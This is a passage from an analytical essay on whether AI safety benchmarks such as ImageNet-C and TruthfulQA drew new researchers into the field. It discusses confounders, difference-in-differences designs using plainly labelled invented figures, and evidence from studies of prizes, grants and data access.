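Comparable attendance and submission figures for workshops on uncertainty and robustness, or on interpretability, do not seem to be public. Figures from 2019 to 2026 would show whether workshops on benchmarked topics grew faster than others. NeurIPS 2022 had about 60 workshops, one of which had safety in its title. Others covered distribution shift and robustness in sequence models, so researchers on those topics could meet without using the safety label. Apparently none had interpretability in its title, although interpretability became the largest safety subfield at the main conferences the next year. Titles from a single year are weak evidence, but they do not suggest that a subfield needed a dedicated workshop before it could grow.

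The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* page lists the ML Safety Workshop and the 2022 challenge among its past projects. The Center has continued to fund benchmarks, and its SafeBench competition offers $250,000 to people who create new ones for safety. The Center does not appear to have published the before-and-after comparison that the 2023 analysts recommended, though the interviewers who spoke to 97 researchers in 2022 did follow up with them.

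The closest thing to a follow-up comes from a funder. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, a staff member at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, writes that the organisation's surveys and conversations suggest past efforts to bring people into the field had "large and predictable effects" on people who now work on AI safety. Open Philanthropy paid for the prizes in the 2022 challenge, so it has a stake in whether such efforts worked.

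Surveys of people who now work on safety also leave out everyone who attended an event and went back to their old subject. Suppose 300 people attend a workshop, 6 later work on safety, and 5 of the 6 say the workshop mattered. A survey of safety researchers would find that the workshop influenced five out of six, although it influenced the careers of fewer than 2% of attendees.

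## Why the data cannot settle the cause, and what study could

Papers, citations and attendance figures record what researchers did. Whether benchmarks caused it depends on what the same researchers would have done without them, which no one can observe. No one seems to have estimated this for safety benchmarks, but economists and other scholars have estimated the effects of prizes, grants and datasets, and their methods could be used here.

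### No history without the benchmark

ODIN appeared eight months after the softmax baseline and beat it by a large margin. If Hendrycks and Gimpel had never published the baseline, ODIN's developers might have built the same detector and tested it some other way, or they might have worked on something unrelated to safety. The published record fits both possibilities.

Grant competitions are easier to study, because applicants who narrowly lost show roughly what the winners would have done without the money. Benchmarks have no such comparison group, because anyone can use one as soon as its builders post it.

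People also tend to build benchmarks where interest is already rising. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* found that fewer new language benchmarks appeared in 2020, and that most of them were about inference and reasoning, probably because models were getting better at those tasks. Suppose a topic has 10 papers in one year, 20 in the next and 40 in the third, when someone releases a benchmark. If 80 papers follow in the fourth year, a before-and-after comparison would make it look as if the benchmark had doubled output, even though output was already doubling every year.

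### Other changes in the same years

Machine learning as a whole grew while these benchmarks were spreading. Measuring a topic as a share of all papers only partly corrects for this, because the range of work published at machine learning venues changed too. According to *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences*, 5% of language-processing authors who started in 2019 published mostly at general machine learning venues, compared with 21% of those who started in 2024. Some of the growth at those venues therefore came from researchers changing where they published rather than what they studied.

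Language models are harder to correct for, because they affected some topics much more than others. *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall* (2024) found that after ChatGPT's release, the number of language model papers rose steeply, while other machine learning papers increased modestly and papers on neither topic hardly increased at all. A student who began working on jailbreaks in May 2023 might have been responding to a new benchmark or to ChatGPT's popularity. Comparing jailbreak papers with machine learning as a whole would not separate these influences.

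### What papers leave out

Papers show what people worked on but seldom why, and career incentives are one reason to be careful about inferring motives. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) compared researchers whose first ICLR submissions were accepted with similar researchers whose submissions were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology firms by about 3 percentage points after one year, and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the following two years. A student who wants such a job might pick a safety benchmark as a quick way to get a paper accepted.

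Counts of accepted papers also depend on reviewers. If researchers submit 100 safety papers every year, and reviewers accept 10 one year and 30 three years later because the subject has become respectable, the count triples without anyone joining the field. These counts also omit safety writing on blogs and forums.

People who leave academia create a similar gap. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that, five years after the move, researchers who join the large firms publish about 57% less than those who take tenure-track university jobs. A recruit who takes up robustness and then works on it at a company for a decade could look like someone who dropped the subject.

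### Recruits taken from other safety work

A benchmark can bring many people to its own problem while adding few to safety research overall. If 30 people take up a jailbreak benchmark and 20 of them would otherwise have studied scalable oversight, safety research gains only 10 people. Counting jailbreak papers would not reveal this, because the count would include work by all 30.

Similar displacement has happened elsewhere in AI. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied how publishing changed after a neural network trained on graphics chips unexpectedly won the 2012 ImageNet contest. They used 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. To estimate what would have happened at AI conferences without the win, they used a weighted mix of conferences in other areas, which it had hardly affected. Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year per AI conference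 than this estimate, and elite universities 40 more. Universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer, and those ranked 301 to 500 published 5 fewer. Ahmed and Wahed attribute the split partly to unequal access to computing power. Their study concerns which institutions published, not which topics people left, but it shows why a growing total can hide losses.

Displacement may also affect which problems researchers solve. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) reports a laboratory experiment in which people chose among projects of unknown value. Revealing the value of one project that was attractive but not the best led to fewer breakthroughs, because more people waited for others to explore. In research on the genetic causes of disease, the paper found that diseases with early evidence of a promising gene were 16 percentage points less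 likely to yield breakthroughs than diseases where early efforts had failed. A benchmark similarly shows where progress is possible, so it might draw people away from harder safety problems that have no score, though nobody has tested this for safety.

### Following authors before and after a release

A better study would compare each benchmark's topic with similar topics that got no new benchmark at the time. The researchers would list everyone who published on any of these topics, then trace each person's papers for several years before and after the benchmark's release.

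Researchers could analyse the result with difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison topic from the change in the benchmarked topic over the same years. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both topics equally, such as the growth of the field.

All the numbers in this table are invented. They are the average number of people per year who publish on each topic for the first time, in the five years before the release and the five years after it.

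| Newcomers' earlier work (invented numbers) | Benchmarked topic: before → after | Comparison topic: before → after | Difference in differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated topic | 40 → 90 | 40 → 70 | 50 − 30 = 20 |
| None (first-time authors) | 30 → 110 | 30 → 60 | 80 − 30 = 50 |
| Nearly the same problem under another name | 30 → 60 | 30 → 40 | 30 − 10 = 20 |
| All newcomers | 100 → 260 | 100 → 170 | 160 − 70 = 90 |

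A before-and-after comparison would suggest that the benchmark drew 160 extra newcomers a year. The comparison topic gained 70 without a benchmark, so the estimate falls to 90. If other causes explained all the growth, both topics would have grown by about the same amount and the last column would be close to zero. If relabeling explained it, most of the extra people would be in the row for nearly the same problem. If attraction explained it, they would be in the rows for unrelated topics and first-time authors.

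The number of recruits depends heavily on whether first-time authors are counted. Leaving out people who came from nearly the same problem gives 70 recruits a year, and leaving out first-time authors as well gives 20. Which figure to report depends on whether one thinks students choose their own topics (70) or supervisors choose for them (20).

Checking who supervised the new authors would narrow the range. Suppose 35 of the 50 extra first-time authors joined supervisors who had already published on the topic. Counting only the other 15 gives 35 recruits a year. That count may still be too strict, because a benchmark could persuade an established group to put more of its students on the problem.

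### When the subtraction goes wrong

The method assumes that the two topics would have changed by the same amount without the benchmark. Researchers cannot check this directly, but they can check whether the topics moved together before the release. If the gap between them was already widening, the benchmark probably followed rising interest. Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar problem in their data, where accepted and rejected authors were already moving to large firms at different rates. They gave more weight to rejected authors who resembled the accepted ones, which removed the difference and raised their estimate of the effect above the original 2.4 points.

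When topics differ in size, the estimated effect also depends on how growth is measured. Suppose a benchmarked topic grows from 100 newcomers to 200 while a smaller comparison topic grows from 50 to 100. Subtracting the second increase from the first gives an effect of 50 recruits, but comparing percentage growth gives no effect, because both topics doubled. The researchers would have to choose the measure before seeing the results, so that they couldn't pick whichever gave the answer they preferred.

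A benchmark can look more effective than it was if it drew people away from the comparison topic. In the invented table, 90 people a year moved from unrelated work to the benchmarked topic and 70 moved to the comparison topic. Perhaps 80 would have moved to each without the benchmark, which drew 10 people away from the comparison topic. The true gain was then 10, but the method gives 20 because it counts the comparison topic's loss as part of the benchmark's effect. If both topics are safety topics, the benchmark brought no additional people into safety research.

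Comparing with topics outside safety would avoid most of this error, but it would not account for changes that affected only safety, such as new grants or public concern about AI. A sensible study would compare with topics both within and outside safety, and treat a large difference between the two results as a warning. It could also detect some displacement directly by checking where the newcomers had worked before.

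Three benchmarks are too few for such a study. If benchmarks had no effect and each benchmarked topic had an even chance of outgrowing its comparison topics, all three would do so one time in eight. Their release dates also limit what each one can show. The softmax baseline came out six years before ChatGPT and ImageNet-C more than three, but TruthfulQA came out little more than a year before it.

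Researchers could study hundreds of events by including benchmarks from the rest of machine learning, and then test whether safety benchmarks did better or worse than the others. They would need to include the many benchmarks that almost nobody used.

### What has moved scientists before

The closest existing model is *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, in which Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) linked 405 prizes, awarded between 1970 and 2007, to 11,539 topics the winners had worked on. They matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown in the same way for ten years in papers, citations and the movement of scientists. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were gaining about 37% more newcomers than the matched topics, and 46% of the newcomers were publishing for the first time.

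If benchmarks attract similar people, the way a benchmark study treats first-time authors would decide its result too. The effects in the prize study were also uneven, with only 60% of the prizewinning topics outgrowing their matches. Jin and colleagues describe the link between prizes and growth as statistical, not causal. A prize committee, like the builder of a benchmark, may recognise a topic that is about to grow quickly, and matching on past growth cannot rule that out. Jin and colleagues did find that funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) stayed flat after the prizes in 2,853 topics with NIH grants, so that money does not explain the growth.

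Free data resemble a benchmark more than a prize does. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, studied images of the Earth from NASA's Landsat satellites. In 1995 the price fell from $4,400 to $2,500 an image, and scientists were allowed to share them. Cloud and technical faults had left some places with far fewer good images than others, so the change should have helped research on well-photographed places most. The researchers compared the two kinds of place before and after 1995, and estimated that better access roughly tripled the number of papers. Better access particularly helped scientists in poorer countries and at lower-ranked institutions, and the newcomers brought new topics.

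ImageNet-C allows a similar comparison, because image researchers could use it from 2019 but speech and text researchers could not. If robustness research grew faster for images than for speech and text after 2019, but not before, that would be better evidence that the benchmark attracted researchers than growth in image robustness research alone. The comparison would still assume that nothing else favoured images in those years.

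A resource can also influence people who never use it. In *How Does Data Access Shape Science?*, Nagaraj and Tranchero (2023) followed economists as the US Census Bureau opened secure centres for confidential data, 31 of them by 2019. Because the centres opened at different times, they could compare economists who had one at their university with those who did not yet have one. A local centre more than doubled use of the data. Economists who did not use the data, but cited research based on it or had colleagues who used it, also moved towards related topics. A benchmark study that counted only people who reported a score would miss this influence.

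Getting established scientists to change topics seems expensive. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, studied NIH grants for narrow topics chosen by the agency. He compared applicants with equally good proposals whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners' papers moved towards the agency's topic, but the effect faded after four to five years. He estimated from scientists' decisions about which competitions to enter that a researcher would need to expect roughly $4 million in funding to change direction by 30%.

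A free dataset is unlikely to do what a grant of that size does, which suggests that benchmarks mostly move people who can switch topics easily. Many machine learning researchers may be able to, because they need no new animals or laboratory equipment, and students have even less to give up. The fading is a reason to follow authors for at least five years after a release, since a shorter study could mistake a temporary shift for a lasting one. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, the journal version of the NIH study, adds that targeted grants may still be worth their extra cost because they attract more productive scientists. A benchmark study should therefore look at who switched as well as how many.

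### Available data and what needs judgement

Most of the records are public. OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, lists papers by author, so a study could use it to find researchers' earlier work. Semantic Scholar shows which papers cite a benchmark and labels some citations by purpose, such as background or method. OpenReview, the website that handles ICLR's peer review, holds the conference's accepted and rejected submissions since 2017, so a study could also count unsuccessful attempts to work on a topic. The 2026 conference count's code and its classifications of every paper are also public.

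Job histories are harder to get. Miserocchi and colleagues tried to match almost 900,000 computer science authors by name and employer to profiles on a professional networking site, and kept about 150,000. Around 45% of these had lived or worked in the United States, while China accounted for at most 6%. Such profiles would therefore provide little evidence about Duan's claim that benchmarks would draw Chinese researchers in particular.

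Leaderboard records would not identify a benchmark's users either. *Mapping global dynamics* checked a random sample of 365 papers that cited 20 benchmarks. Only a small fraction reported any result on the benchmark they cited, and 14 (about 4%) reported a new record. Papers With Code had captured only about a third of the records. Researchers would have to search the papers' full texts to find out who had reported results.

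Several decisions need human readers:

- Which topics are similar enough to compare. Interpretability and robustness, for example, use different methods.
- Whether someone's earlier work was on the same problem. Ana's move from calibration to OOD detection could go in the row for unrelated topics or the row for nearly the same problem.
- Whether an author already had ties to the safety community that did not appear in any paper, such as forum posts or an unacknowledged fellowship.

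Two readers could classify the same sample of authors without knowing when the benchmark came out, then report how often they agreed. A computer could help with the second decision by measuring how similar the wording is in an author's old and new papers. This would replace a yes-or-no judgement with a degree of change, as in Myers's estimate for a 30% shift.

### What a survey would add

Only the researchers can say what else they were considering. A survey could ask newcomers, soon after their first paper on a topic, who proposed it and what they would have worked on instead. It should ask an open question about their influences before listing any, since seeing benchmarks on a list would prompt people to choose them. It should also ask the same questions of newcomers to the comparison topics and of people who have since left.

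Some answers would still be unreliable, because people forget, and a student may prefer to say that concern about AI led to a project that a supervisor assigned. The answers are most useful alongside the publication records. If the records suggest that a benchmark brought in 70 people a year, but most of the newcomers say they would have chosen the same topic anyway, either the estimate or the answers are wrong, and the comparison topic is the first thing to check.

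A cheaper start would be to follow up with the 13 researchers who said in the 2022 interviews that they might work on alignment. With their permission, someone could look up what they have published since and ask them whether a benchmark played any part.

Random selection is the surest way to deal with the missing history. A funder with 20 safety problems ready to become benchmarks could choose 10 at random, fund those now, and delay the other 10 for five years. Interest might already be rising in some of the 20, but random selection would spread those problems across both groups. With only 10 problems in each group, the study could detect only a large effect, and other people could build benchmarks for the delayed problems in the meantime.
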